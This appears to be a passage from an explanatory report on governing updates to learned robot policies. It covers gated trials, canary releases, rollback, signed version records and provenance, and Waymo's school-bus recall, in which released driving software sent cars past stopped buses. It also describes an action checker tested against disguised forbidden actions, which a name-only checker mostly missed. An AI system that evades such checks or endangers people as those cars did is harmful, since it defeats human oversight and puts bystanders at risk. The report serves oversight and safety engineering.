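One task, block sorting, accounts for much of that nine-point gain over the frozen policy. The frozen system succeeded in 61% of its working trials on this task but only 6% of the final tests, after its performance had collapsed late in the run. Robo-COP scored 60%. Without this task, the average gain is four points. Robo-COP also gained 5.5 points on the four tasks where it kept the original policy, so part of the overall improvement must come from its notes or from chance.

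Robo-COP finished below the frozen system on three of the six tasks where it adopted an update: 72% against 90% at taking bananas out of a bin, 76% against 90% at finding the biggest fruit, and 86% against 92% at returning a misplaced object. The updates may not have caused these gaps, since the two systems had also accumulated different notes and each ran only once per task. Still, passing the trial window doesn't guarantee that a robot will be better than the original.

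The reverts look more useful. On the four tasks where Robo-COP rejected its first candidate, the comparison system that retrained on a fixed schedule released every version. It finished below the frozen system on three of them. The trials also didn't noticeably disrupt the work. Robo-COP succeeded in 73.2% of its attempts while learning, compared with 68.7% for the frozen system.

On a real arm, the researchers shortened the window to ten attempts and tried three tasks, each with 20 final tests. Robo-COP adopted an update for one task and succeeded in 14 of the 20 tests, compared with 7 for the frozen policy. It reverted a second update and finished with the same score as the frozen policy. It skipped training for the third task, and when the researchers forced an update without the checks, successes fell from 8 out of 20 to 4. These results are consistent with the case for checking updates,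 although the drop on the third task could easily be chance.

None of the conditions covers force, speed or distance from people. A depot copying the method would need to add those limits before the window opened, because the candidate handles real parcels from its first attempt.

### What EmbodiedGovBench measures

*EmbodiedGovBench* tests whether a robot system detects an upgrade and respects the new permissions, but not whether the new version is better. In each of its 25 upgrade scenarios, a simulated household robot is partway through a task when a skill changes version, loses a permission or goes out of support. The system should detect the change, recheck its plan, and continue or refuse.

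The benchmark compares a planner with added governance controls to three without them. The governed planner detected every upgrade and never violated the new permissions. The others detected between 40% and 68% of upgrades and had violation rates of 28% to 50%. But the governed planner averaged only 0.32 out of 1 on adapting its plan and completed 80% of the tasks, while the others completed all of them.

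The governed planner contains a version checker, so its perfect detection score mostly shows that the checker works. The upgrade results also don't measure forgetting or successful rollback.

The benchmark also does not independently confirm the staged-upgrade study, because all five of its authors also worked on *Governed Capability Evolution* and both papers belong to the same seven-paper research programme. The benchmark paper discloses this link, and its authors want outside experts to review its scoring rules.

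### What a shadow run misses once the robot touches something

In Qin and colleagues' experiment, 40% of the regressions found before activation appeared only in shadow runs. The sandbox missed every case of unstable retrying, for example. The 40% leaves out regressions that neither stage found, so it isn't the share of all regressions that a shadow run would catch.

Shadow runs are also harder for a robot arm than for a web service, which can send a copy of each request to the new version. An arm has only one gripper, and whatever it does changes the next camera image. If version 7 closes on a tube and version 8 would have closed two centimetres further along, the next image shows the result of version 7's grip. The log can't show whether version 8's grip would have bent the tube or let it roll away.

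Suppose the two versions choose effectively the same action in 99% of decisions, and a parcel takes 60 decisions. If the disagreements are independent, the versions agree on every decision for only 55% of parcels. In the other 45%, the recording no longer shows the episode version 8 would have produced after the first disagreement, because version 8 is then choosing actions for situations that version 7 created.

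Qin and colleagues avoid this by running the shadow version in a parallel simulator. Their main robot was simulated too, so the copy could match it closely. A depot would need a simulator that predicts how cardboard gives under a gripper, and any errors in its predictions would affect the results. On a real arm, for example, a shadow candidate never touches a tube, so it can't fail a grip and trigger a retry. The 40% may therefore be too optimistic for shadow runs on real arms.

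Shadow runs reveal more about what happens before contact. They can show that version 8 crashes, computes its actions too late, or commands a fast swing when a person comes into view. They use the depot's own parcels and lighting, which bench tests may lack. The team can also collect the scenes where the two versions' actions differ most and try those first on a test arm.

### What two arms can show

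A canary release fills some of this gap because version 8 moves real parcels on two of the forty arms while the others still run version 7. If a batch of damp boxes arrives, drops will rise on every arm, so the team won't blame the update. Robo-COP's trial window lacks this side-by-side check because it compares the candidate with the incumbent's earlier attempts.

The two arms should handle the same mix of parcels as the other arms. An arm at the end of the belt may get mostly small boxes, so an absence of failures there is little evidence that it can handle tubes. The team should also set the length of the trial and the conditions for rollback before the trial starts, and those conditions should cover grip force and speed.

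Neither Qin and colleagues nor the Robo-COP study tested a canary release across a fleet. Arithmetic suggests that canaries catch common faults well but rare ones poorly. At one parcel a minute over an eight-hour shift, two arms handle 960 parcels a day. If version 8 drops one parcel in fifty, the team will see about 19 drops on the first day. If it does something dangerous once in 100,000 parcels, a three-day canary has about a 3% chance of revealing it. After full release, the forty arms would do it about once every five days.

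Running the canary longer adds evidence slowly, since two arms would need more than three months to handle 100,000 parcels. For rare dangers, the team has to rely more on deliberately searching for failures and on limits enforced outside the policy.

### Rolling back a robot

On a web server, rollback mostly means sending new requests to the old software. A robot may be holding a tube over a walkway when the order arrives. It has to stop or finish the movement safely, put the tube down, and reach a position from which version 7 can start. Only then can it load the old weights, along with the scaling file and camera settings that belong to them. (The record should also show that whoever ordered the change had the authority to do so.)

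Robo-COP shows that stored notes also need to be rechecked when the model version changes. While a candidate is on trial, the orchestrator may note that the VLA is bad at grasping. After a revert, that note would wrongly steer the orchestrator away from the incumbent. The system therefore marks such advice as unverified for the restored version and lets later episodes test it again. It does the same after an adoption, since old warnings may no longer apply.

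Qin and colleagues tested rollback by activating upgrades and then adding sensor noise, slower motors, unfamiliar object positions or all of these together. Rollback restored a safe, working state in 79.8% of cases according to the abstract, or 79.6% in the detailed results. The rate was close to 80% for each separate disturbance.

One rollback in five therefore failed, even though the simulator can restore the robot's state instantly. The researchers note that a real arm would have to return to a safe position while still in contact with objects. Some of the failures may be due to the test's design, because the disturbance came from the robot's surroundings. A dirty camera stays dirty after the robot goes back to version 7, and version 7 may cope with it no better. The result of zero unsafe activations comes from a different experiment, so these failures don't contradict it.

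Even a perfect rollback can't undo physical damage, such as a crushed tube or an injury to a person the arm has hit. Rollback limits how often the harm happens again, so its value depends on how much harm the team can accept before it reacts. The team may reasonably wait for three crushed tubes before withdrawing version 8, but it should not wait for even one injury. To prevent injuries, the team has to trigger the rollback on an earlier sign, such as a command above the speed limit that the limiter blocked.

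Rollback also brings back the old version's faults. Suppose version 8 fixed a fast swing near the walkway but crushes tubes in glossy wrapping. Returning to version 7 would stop the crushing but restore the fast swing. The depot would have to either roll back and close the walkway again, or keep version 8 and sort the glossy tubes by hand until version 9 is ready.

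## What a version record must contain

Returning arms to version 7 requires only a working copy of that version and a list of the arms that need it. An outsider investigating dropped tubes has to find out which episodes trained version 8, which ones the team left out, what the team tested, who approved the release, and which arms were running version 8 when the tubes were dropped.

A version record usually connects these facts with hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. The investigator can hash the file on an arm and check whether it's the one the team tested. The file name isn't enough to establish this, because anyone can rename a file.

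### A record for version 8

A short record for the parcel arms might look like this. Every entry is invented, and real hashes are much longer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash 9c41 |
| Parent | Version 7, hash 2be7 |
| Other files that affect actions | Scaling file 77d0, camera settings e31a, speed limiter 05bc |
| Episodes admitted | 900 bags, 900 boxes, 600 tubes; list hash a86f |
| Episodes excluded | 310, each with a reason; list hash c019 |
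| Episode review | Vision-language model R2; a person checked 60 uncertain cases |
| Training | Code revision 4d2, random seed 3, 20% chance of drawing each batch from old data |
| Robot body | Six-joint arm, rubber gripper pads, overhead camera |
| Release gate | Fixed on 2 March, before testing; first attempt |
| Tests | 117 pairs per task. Bags: 104 wins, no losses. Boxes and tubes: no losses |
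| Known failures | Drops bags heavier than 3 kg |
| Not tested | Wet parcels, glossy wrapping |
| Approval | Depot manager, by name, 9 March, for arms 11 and 12 only |
| Service | Arms 11 and 12 from 06:00 on 10 March to 14:10 on 12 March, then version 7 |

A version record must describe the robot's body because the test results apply only to that body. If a depot later fits harder gripper pads, the weights and their hash stay the same, but nobody has tested version 8 with those pads.

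The "not tested" row is the easiest one to leave out. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* proposes a similar record for robotics papers, a one-page deployment-evidence card. It covers the robot, the site, the number of trials, human interventions, delays, the safety monitor and the fallback mode. It also covers how much of the old behaviour the team retested and how often rollback worked. Authors would have to state which of these they didn't measure, so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a good one. They would also state whether each safety result came from sensor logs, tests or expert judgement.

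Ando, who works at Panasonic, presents no new data and acknowledges that there is no large-scale evidence that the wider framework predicts how robots perform in service. A depot could gather some of that evidence by checking whether versions with more untested conditions later need more human takeovers. Even without that evidence, the row takes little work to add, and it lets whoever approves a version know what has not been tested. The manager who signed for version 8 knew that nobody had tested glossy wrapping, and that gap is a good reason to start with two arms.

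### Tracing dropped tubes to the training data

On 11 March, arm 12 drops three tubes. The service entry shows that it was running version 8. The investigator hashes the weights and the scaling file on the arm, and both hashes match the record, so nobody has swapped in a different file.

The three tubes that the version 8 arms dropped all had glossy wrapping. In the same two days, the 38 arms on version 7 handled 262 glossy tubes and dropped one, while the two arms on version 8 handled 14 and dropped three. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, so the wrapping alone doesn't explain the drops, and the update is the likely cause.

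She then opens the list of admitted episodes and finds glossy wrapping in only three of the 600 tube episodes, compared with 52 in version 7's list. She finds the reason in the list of excluded episodes, which contains 41 glossy tubes marked "outcome not visible". Glare had hidden the gripper in the last frame, so the reviewing model rejected these episodes, although the arm had placed nearly all of the tubes correctly. Version 8 therefore trained on almost no glossy tubes and may have lost the ability to hold them.

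Without the excluded list, she would have seen that examples of glossy tubes were scarce, but not that the team had discarded plenty of them. The fix would also have taken longer, because the team would have gone out to collect episodes it already had.

The missing episodes are only a possible cause so far. Training on bags may have weakened the arm's grip on all smooth surfaces, in which case restoring the 41 episodes would achieve little. The record includes the code revision and settings, so the team can check by retraining with those episodes included and everything else unchanged, then testing both policies on glossy tubes. The investigator can also look for other versions whose episodes model R2 reviewed, since those may lack shiny parcels too.

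### RoboLineage's chain of records

*RoboLineage* builds a chain like this around a lab's existing training software. It stores each step as a small structured file that contains the hashes of the files it depends on.

A vision-language model first reviews the recording of each episode and notes the outcome, where any failure happened, and which frames support that judgement. Fixed rules then determine whether the episode may enter training. The system decides separately whether a person should review the episode, so a successful but unclear episode can both enter training and be sent for review. Useful failures go into a separate pool, where engineers can study them without the policy learning to imitate them.

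Before training starts, the system writes a dataset lock, an unchangeable list of the selected episodes with their hashes, the robot's profile and the task rules. The new policy's record contains the hash of that lock, the parent policy and the code revision. After testing, the system writes a deployment ticket with a recommendation to deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data, and the version to return to. The ticket is advisory. A person confirms the decision, and the lab's own software changes the policy. Later corrections add new files instead of replacing old ones, so if an operator overrules the model, both decisions stay on record.

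To test the review step, the researchers had two experts label 500 episodes from 25 tasks. The experts rejected 194. The full system admitted four of those to training, or 2.1%, while the same vision-language model admitted 16.0% when it judged sampled video frames directly. The full system also kept out 14 of the 306 episodes the experts had accepted.

With only four errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5%. In one of the four, a stack of cubes looked stable in the last camera view, but a cube slid out of place after the robot let go. The researchers also note that cameras may not be enough for tasks that depend on force. At the depot, a tube crushed on its underside could pass the review as a success.

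Version 8's record names the reviewing model because the choice of model also affects the results. On a subset with 100 bad episodes, the main model admitted two, while an openly available model running on the lab's own computers admitted six and sent about twice as many episodes to people.

Two operators timed how long it took to prepare a training run, over 12 sessions of 30 episodes each. It took 130.2 minutes with the lab's usual scripts and spreadsheets and 54.3 minutes with *RoboLineage*, excluding the one-time setup and the training itself. Collecting episodes took about 40 minutes either way. Most of the saving came from review, which fell from 59.2 minutes to 9.4 because people no longer watched every video. The model calls cost $11.60 per session. A lab that reviews episodes this way relies on the model to keep bad ones out, so it should have people recheck a random sample.

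The automated selection did not noticeably reduce the policies' success rates. On eight tasks, the experts and the system each chose 60 training episodes from the same 100. Policies trained on the experts' choices succeeded in 93.1% of trials, and those trained on the system's choices in 92.7%, with 60 trials per task.

The records also helped the robots improve. In another experiment, different planners chose what data to collect over three rounds, and the researchers then evaluated each final policy in a separate 60-trial test. They repeated this three times per planner.

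| Planner | Stacking cubes | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 25.0% | 26.7% |
| Random collection | 36.7% | 37.8% |
| *RoboLineage* without earlier rounds' records | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| *RoboLineage* | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Human expert | 86.7% | 81.1% |

Keeping the earlier records added 12 to 13 points, which gives a team a reason to keep them even if it is never audited. The size of the gain is uncertain because it was measured in only three runs on two tasks.

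The experiments provide less evidence about auditing itself. No outsider tried to trace a fault, and the researchers didn't test what the dataset locks and deployment tickets each contribute. They also haven't tried the system on a distributed fleet, so it's still unclear how to record which robots ran which version.

The records are easy to store, but the video behind them takes up far more space. *RoboLineage*'s structured files average 68 KiB per episode, compared with 72.6 MiB for the raw recording. Forty arms each handling a parcel a minute produce 19,200 episodes in an eight-hour shift, so the depot would store about 1.25 GiB of records and 1.3 TiB of recordings a day. It could reasonably keep every record, but only the recordings that it used for training, testing or investigating a fault, any that the law requires, and a random sample of the rest.

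### When a robot changes its own weights

A hash identifies a file only as it was when somebody hashed it. If arm 12 learns on board, the first update changes its weights, and the hash in version 8's record then identifies a policy the arm no longer runs. If the arm instead learns by adding notes to a memory, the hash of its weights doesn't change.

Hashing the arm's weights and memory after every change would identify each state exactly, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had tested or permitted the change. *Governable Individuals* proposes tying the robot's identity to a fixed contract instead. The operator writes the contract, which states what the robot is for, what it may not do, which capabilities and bodies it may use, and who may update it. The contract's hash, called the identity digest, serves as the robot's identity.

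The robot may learn new skills without approval as long as they stay within the contract, and it logs each change. Any change that would widen the contract, such as a new kind of action, a new body or a new model supplier, needs the operator's signature and adds a new digest to a public log. For example, a robot may remember to grip lower on a flexible glass shelf, but it is not allowed to turn this into a general rule that overrides grip limits whenever it is unsure.

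A program outside the policy enforces the contract. It intercepts each proposed action and checks its effects (what it would read, write, change or spend) instead of its name. The researchers tested several such programs in software, without a robot, against 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden action. A program that checked only names let through 75% of them, and one that traced actual effects let through none. The results were identical across all four kinds of effect, so the 32 attempts may amount to fewer than 32 independent tests.

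Two approaches that would make this program unnecessary failed in tests. Teaching small language models the operator's rule made them more cautious in general but didn't reliably make them follow that rule. Questioning a model to check that nobody had replaced it failed because two leading models from different companies gave identical answers to all 24 questions.

The researchers disclose a stake in AEROS, a system they built that implements the robot life cycle they describe. Qin and Luan, who led the staged-upgrade study, are also the first two authors here. The effect-tracing program is separate from AEROS. The researchers know of no one who has taken a single robot through its whole service life under these controls.

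The guarantee also depends on a sound checker, one that never passes an action whose effects break the contract. Such checkers exist for restricted sets of actions, but no program can determine the effects of every possible program. A parcel arm's checker can use a distance sensor to check speed near a person, but to check that a grip won't crush a cardboard tube, it would have to predict how the cardboard behaves.

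More importantly for updates, the contract limits what a robot may do, not how well it does it. An arm that gradually forgets how to hold tubes stays within the contract, and the digest doesn't change. A depot that allowed learning on board would still need to save and hash each arm's weights and memory, perhaps every night, and test some of the copies. After a fault at noon, the investigator could start from the previous night's copy and work through the morning's logged changes.

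The researchers note that an operator who receives too many signing requests may approve them without reading. They suggest lighter approval for routine changes within a range the operator has already accepted.

### What a signature proves

A hash shows that two files are the same, but not where either came from, so the approver signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. *Sentry* (2025) describes this procedure in Sigstore, a system for signing software. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification uses Sigstore's format to cover the hashes of every file in a model's directory, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). This suits a robot because its scaling file matters as much as its weights.

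The manager's signature on version 8 therefore proves that someone with her key approved those files and that nobody has altered them since. The signature would be just as valid if the team had tested twenty tubes instead of 117 pairs, or had marked crushed tubes as successes.

A signature also can't prove that the listed episodes produced the weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current methods lack an efficient way to tie evidence about training data to the resulting model. A dataset lock is therefore a precise claim by the team about what it trained on, and a dishonest team could train on episodes that differ from those it listed.

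Even a simple conversion of the weights can be hard to check. Many users run compressed language models, which store each weight with fewer bits, and someone other than the original developer often compresses them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of these compressed files. None recorded the full software environment that produced the files, partly because the file format has no field for it, so nobody could rebuild a file from its record alone. The signature on the original weights doesn't cover the compressed copy.

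Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four collections that published their other inputs. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied a compiler setting and the exact compression recipe for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five on another.

Robotics teams also compress policies to fit the robot's computer. If the depot does this, its record needs the compression settings and the hash of the compressed file. The gate has to test that file too, because compression slightly changes the policy.

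People with access to the recordings still have to judge whether the tests were adequate. An auditor could watch 60 randomly chosen episodes from the 2,400 that trained version 8. If all 60 are labeled correctly, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 2,400 are mislabeled. She could also repeat some of the tube tests with parcels she chooses herself.

A false record is harder to produce when different people must sign for different steps. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes in-toto, which verifies that an authorised party carried out each step in producing a piece of software. The depot could require one person's signature on the training run and another's on the test results, so that an engineer who wants version 8 released can't certify it alone.

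### Delivering the approved version to forty arms

The arms have to check these signatures before loading a policy, because somebody doing it by hand for forty arms will eventually forget. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but users must still enforce the check manually at download.

If a single key signs everything, anyone who steals it can send any policy to the whole fleet. The Update Framework divides signing among four roles, each with its own file (*Roles and metadata*). *ASSURED* (2018), a paper on updating small devices, explains what each role does.

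| Role | What it signs | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of the other roles | Two managers, whose keys stay offline |
| Targets | The description of files that devices may trust | The person who signs off version 8 |
| Snapshot | The current version of the other signed files | The release server |
| Timestamp | A regular statement of which snapshot is the latest | An automatic job that runs every hour |

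A role can also require several keys. If version 8 needs signatures from both the depot manager and a safety engineer, someone who steals only one of their keys can't approve it.

The timestamp protects against what *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) calls a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps serving an outdated version with known faults. At the depot, such an attack could keep the arm using a dangerous fast swing after the team had fixed it. Under The Update Framework, every signed file has an expiry date, so an arm that stops receiving new files can detect that something is wrong. The depot has to decide in advance what the arm does when a file expires, because an ordinary network failure looks the same as an attack.

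The arms can also refuse signed files older than the ones they have already seen, which stops an attacker from reviving a faulty policy. If the depot itself wants to return to version 7, it has to sign new instructions that name version 7 as the current policy, because the arms would refuse the old ones. Somebody with the right key must therefore be available whenever the arms are working.

Uptane, a standard for updating the software in ground vehicles, uses the same four roles and also helps show which robot ran which software. Under Uptane's *Best Practices*, each control unit in a vehicle has its own key and uses it to sign a report of its software version. A central server keeps the matching public keys in an inventory database. An older edition of Uptane also describes a master list of all the software running on a vehicle's units.

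Each parcel arm could send a signed report of its weights, scaling file and camera settings whenever it starts or changes policy. If the depot keeps all these reports, it can use them to fill in the service row of version 8's record instead of relying on an engineer to remember which arms got the update. The reports would still miss anything the arm learned afterwards, unless they covered its memory and current weights.

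None of this prevents the team from altering its own records. A transparency log, which is a list that outsiders can monitor, makes that harder. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* describes how a single published code can commit the log's keeper to exactly one version of the list. If the depot enters each candidate's hash before testing it, the team can't later present its tenth attempt as its first to get a larger error allowance under Ma and Wu's rule. The team could still skip the log, so the test arms should run only policies whose hashes are in it.

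## How robotaxi releases are approved, and what recalls show

A depot's update records would normally stay inside the company. More information is public about robotaxis, because companies must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has also published its method for approving new releases. Its cars still began driving past stopped school buses after a release in August 2025, and some continued to do so after Waymo had installed a fix on every car.

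### How robotaxis differ from robot arms

Robotaxis drive partly with learned models, and their owners repeatedly update whole fleets. The cars also cover many miles between updates. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the school-bus investigation, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. A fault that occurs once in a million miles would therefore show up about twice a week.

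A robotaxi has one job with written rules, and its developer can compare its safety record with the accident records of human drivers. Nobody keeps similar records for people who sort tubes or tidy kitchens. A robotaxi is also meant to avoid touching things, so a traffic simulator doesn't need to predict how cardboard bends, as a simulator for a robot arm handling boxes would. Waymo owns all its cars and knows which software each one runs, which would be harder with home robots that belong to customers.

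The software is different too. Waymo's defect reports describe separate features for predicting what other vehicles will do and for avoiding them. A VLA doesn't have separate features for these tasks, so engineers would probably find it harder to trace a fault to a single change.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review a release. All nine authors work for Waymo, so this is the developer's own account. The industry usually defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some risk to remain as long as it is acceptable.

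| What the criteria test | Criteria | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Lists of hazards and requirements, with the result of each check |
| Crashes and injuries | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users; high-severity scenarios | Staged or simulated conflicts, predicted crash rates |
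| Everyday driving | Road rules; impeded progress | How often a car breaks a rule or stops where it shouldn't |
| Handling of faults | Worst plausible severity of each bug; risk management; field safety | Open issues, deadlines, reports from cars in service |

The collision-avoidance tests present the software with conflicts that another road user starts. Waymo can compare the outcome with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. To predict collision risk, Waymo estimates crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human benchmark. The estimates draw on real crashes and near misses from testing and service, and on simulations of how events might have gone.

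This criterion also compares the candidate with earlier releases. If predicted crashes rise, Waymo tries to trace the rise to particular engineering changes. A separate report tracks other measurements from release to release, but it informs the decision without determining it. Part of the evidence comes from service data on earlier releases, which is useful only while the new software behaves much like the old. Favarò and colleagues accept that a bigger software change can leave Waymo less confident in its predictions.

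For road rules, the review uses test scenes with minimum scores. It also sets targets, such as a success rate per encounter, for certain priority behaviours, which the paper doesn't name. If stopping for school buses isn't among them, a release could get worse at it and still do well on road rules overall, much as a parcel policy could get worse at gripping tubes while its average success rose.

Some of the criteria also conflict. A car that waits too long at a bus may do badly on impeded progress, which counts delays to other vehicles, but leaving too early breaks a road rule. The August release failed at this kind of choice.

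Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on which measurements to use. That is a fair reason not to propose a common standard yet, but without published targets an outsider can't tell whether a release passed easily or barely. Waymo says it sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which should stop it from choosing them after seeing the results.

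### Who makes the decision

Each criterion has a specialist owner who oversees the evaluation and writes and presents a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approved the targets beforehand, then decides.

The board can approve a release with limits. It can cap the fleet's mileage, divide that mileage among cities, exclude conditions such as denser fog, and spread the new software through the fleet in stages. This is a more flexible version of the canary release in the parcel depot.

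Ma and Wu's gate applies a fixed calculation, but Waymo's board weighs the twelve results by judgement. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though a single event can block a release, and they say this has happened. By using judgement, the board can act on one alarming event that would barely change an average. It can also excuse a weak result on one criterion because of a strong result on another, and an outsider would have no way of knowing.

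The paper says little about how disagreements are handled. Senior leaders can question the specialists directly, and the board can change the committee's recommendations on targets, but the paper doesn't describe a vote, a veto for a criterion's owner or a record of dissent. If the owner of the road-rules criterion objected to a release and the board approved it anyway, an investigator would want to find that objection in the version record.

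A release can apparently go ahead with known problems. Waymo tracks any risk that stays above "very low" as an escalated issue, which must be individually approved and resolved by a deadline. This is more realistic than demanding software with no faults, provided somebody enforces the deadlines.

In *Safe to Deploy*, a company post about the method, Waymo promises the same analysis for "safety-relevant software updates", so someone must first decide which updates qualify. A change in how the software predicts traffic might look like a routine improvement, and Waymo hasn't said how it classified the one in August.

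### What the safety case argues

Waymo argues in its safety case that its approval method is sound, so every release that passes should be acceptably safe. This suits frequent updates because the company doesn't need a new argument for each one. It also makes a bad release more serious, because the failure counts against the method as well as the software. Safety experts who don't run the evaluations write the case, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but all of them work inside the company.

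Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, builds its published safety case around the vehicle. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. Five supporting claims state that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The continuous improvement claim is the closest to update control because it covers how the company resolves identified problems.

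Waymo's paper explains more clearly who approves a release, while Aurora's framework shows in more detail how smaller claims support the main one. Neither contains the test results for a particular release, which an auditor would need in order to check the decision.

### The August release

Most of what outsiders know about the school-bus fault comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote and filed. Waymo's cars had long included a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

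The older feature had caused no such problem until another part of the software changed. Tests of each part alone could have missed the fault, because it occurred only when the new predictions, the old feature and a stopped school bus were all present. The report doesn't say whether the August review included such scenes. It also doesn't say whether the new prediction method came from retraining, so although the fleet lost a behaviour it apparently had before, this may not be forgetting in the sense used for robot policies.

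On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Waymo's own monitoring caught this, and the company later identified it as the first known case. On the same day in Atlanta, a car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its far side while children were getting off. The descriptions differ, so these may be separate events. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened its investigation on 17 October.

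In October, Waymo's engineers studied a rise in these events and found the cause. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known event, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those 56 days.

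Going back to the previous release might have been quicker, since by Waymo's account the fault appeared only with the August software. The report doesn't mention rolling back. The older version may have lacked other improvements that Waymo considered important. The depot faced the same dilemma over rolling back version 8.

### A request to stop at school hours

Cameras on all 519 of the Austin school district's buses kept recording violations by Waymo cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the district on 5 November that its software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that five violations had occurred since then. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, because installation continued until 17 November.

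The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in the mornings and afternoons while school buses were running. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo refused. Such a pause fits Waymo's own criterion for field safety, which includes suspending part of the service. Waymo would have lost rides at busy hours, but the pause would have protected children whether or not the fix worked.

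Waymo restricted its service over two faults in 2026. Its cars could slow down for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and then drive into the water. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. Waymo's cars also entered closed construction zones on freeways at speed, and NHTSA records that the company restricted freeway driving in response.

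NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo also wrote, attributes the construction-zone fault partly to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the school-bus fault, the software similarly put a reasonable aim ahead of a more important one. A release test therefore needs scenes in which two rules conflict, as well as scenes for each rule alone.

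In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped service at those hours, fixed the software and planned a recall. On 2 December the Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall, which Waymo filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. A software recall is a formal defect report with a remedy. Every vehicle already had the remedy in this case, so the recall put the defect on public record without changing the cars.

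### When remote staff give the wrong answer

The violations continued. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) describes a video from 19 December in which a car slows but doesn't fully stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it.

The clearest account of a later failure is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a body that investigates accidents and recommends changes. In Austin on 12 January, an empty Waymo car met an oncoming school bus and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed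 the bus, and nobody crashed.

This pass had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it false information, so the November fix could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented the pass. But the software also relied on a single answer from someone hundreds of miles away, when it could have waited until the lights went off. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

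The case means that a release test has to include the people who help the robot, since they may misread a poor image, follow outdated instructions or press the wrong button. A depot whose operators answer requests for help from its robot arms should record which instructions and screens the operators had, alongside the policy version. If the depot later trains on their answers, it also needs to catch the wrong ones, or the next version will learn from them.

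### Did the fix work?

Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update". Austin's figures are consistent with that. The district had documented 19 violations by its letter of 20 November and 24 by mid-January. Five more in eight weeks is a lower rate than before, but those weeks included school holidays, and the public figures don't include how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Violations still continued after the update, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, judged that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

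In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. Waymo described the session as collecting data on light patterns and conditions, so it may not have been a test of the fix. Even as a test, it would have been weak. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the two cars would have made 240 approaches, and a fault that occurs once in 1,000 approaches would have had only a 21% chance of appearing.

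Waymo's safety chief also told CBS News that its cars are better around school buses than human drivers. Austin's cameras now catch a little over 7,000 violations a year. If Waymo's cars had continued at the rate of the first half of the school year, they would have committed about 48 violations, or 0.7% of the total. They would be doing better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that meet stopped buses, and the public figures don't include that share. Even if the comparison favoured Waymo, the district would still have reason to object, because the law requires every driver to stop and a software fault can repeat across a whole fleet.

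Talk1370 (2026) reported that NTSB later added another Austin pass, on 25 March 2026, to its investigation. *NHTSA opened a recall query* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked on 6 November 2026, in a query covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix.

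NHTSA's count, in which most incidents came after the fix, is hard to reconcile with Austin's early count, in which 19 of 24 violations came before the letter of 20 November. NHTSA must be counting many later incidents, other cities or a different selection of events. Its count also doesn't show that the rate rose, because the period after the fix was much longer.

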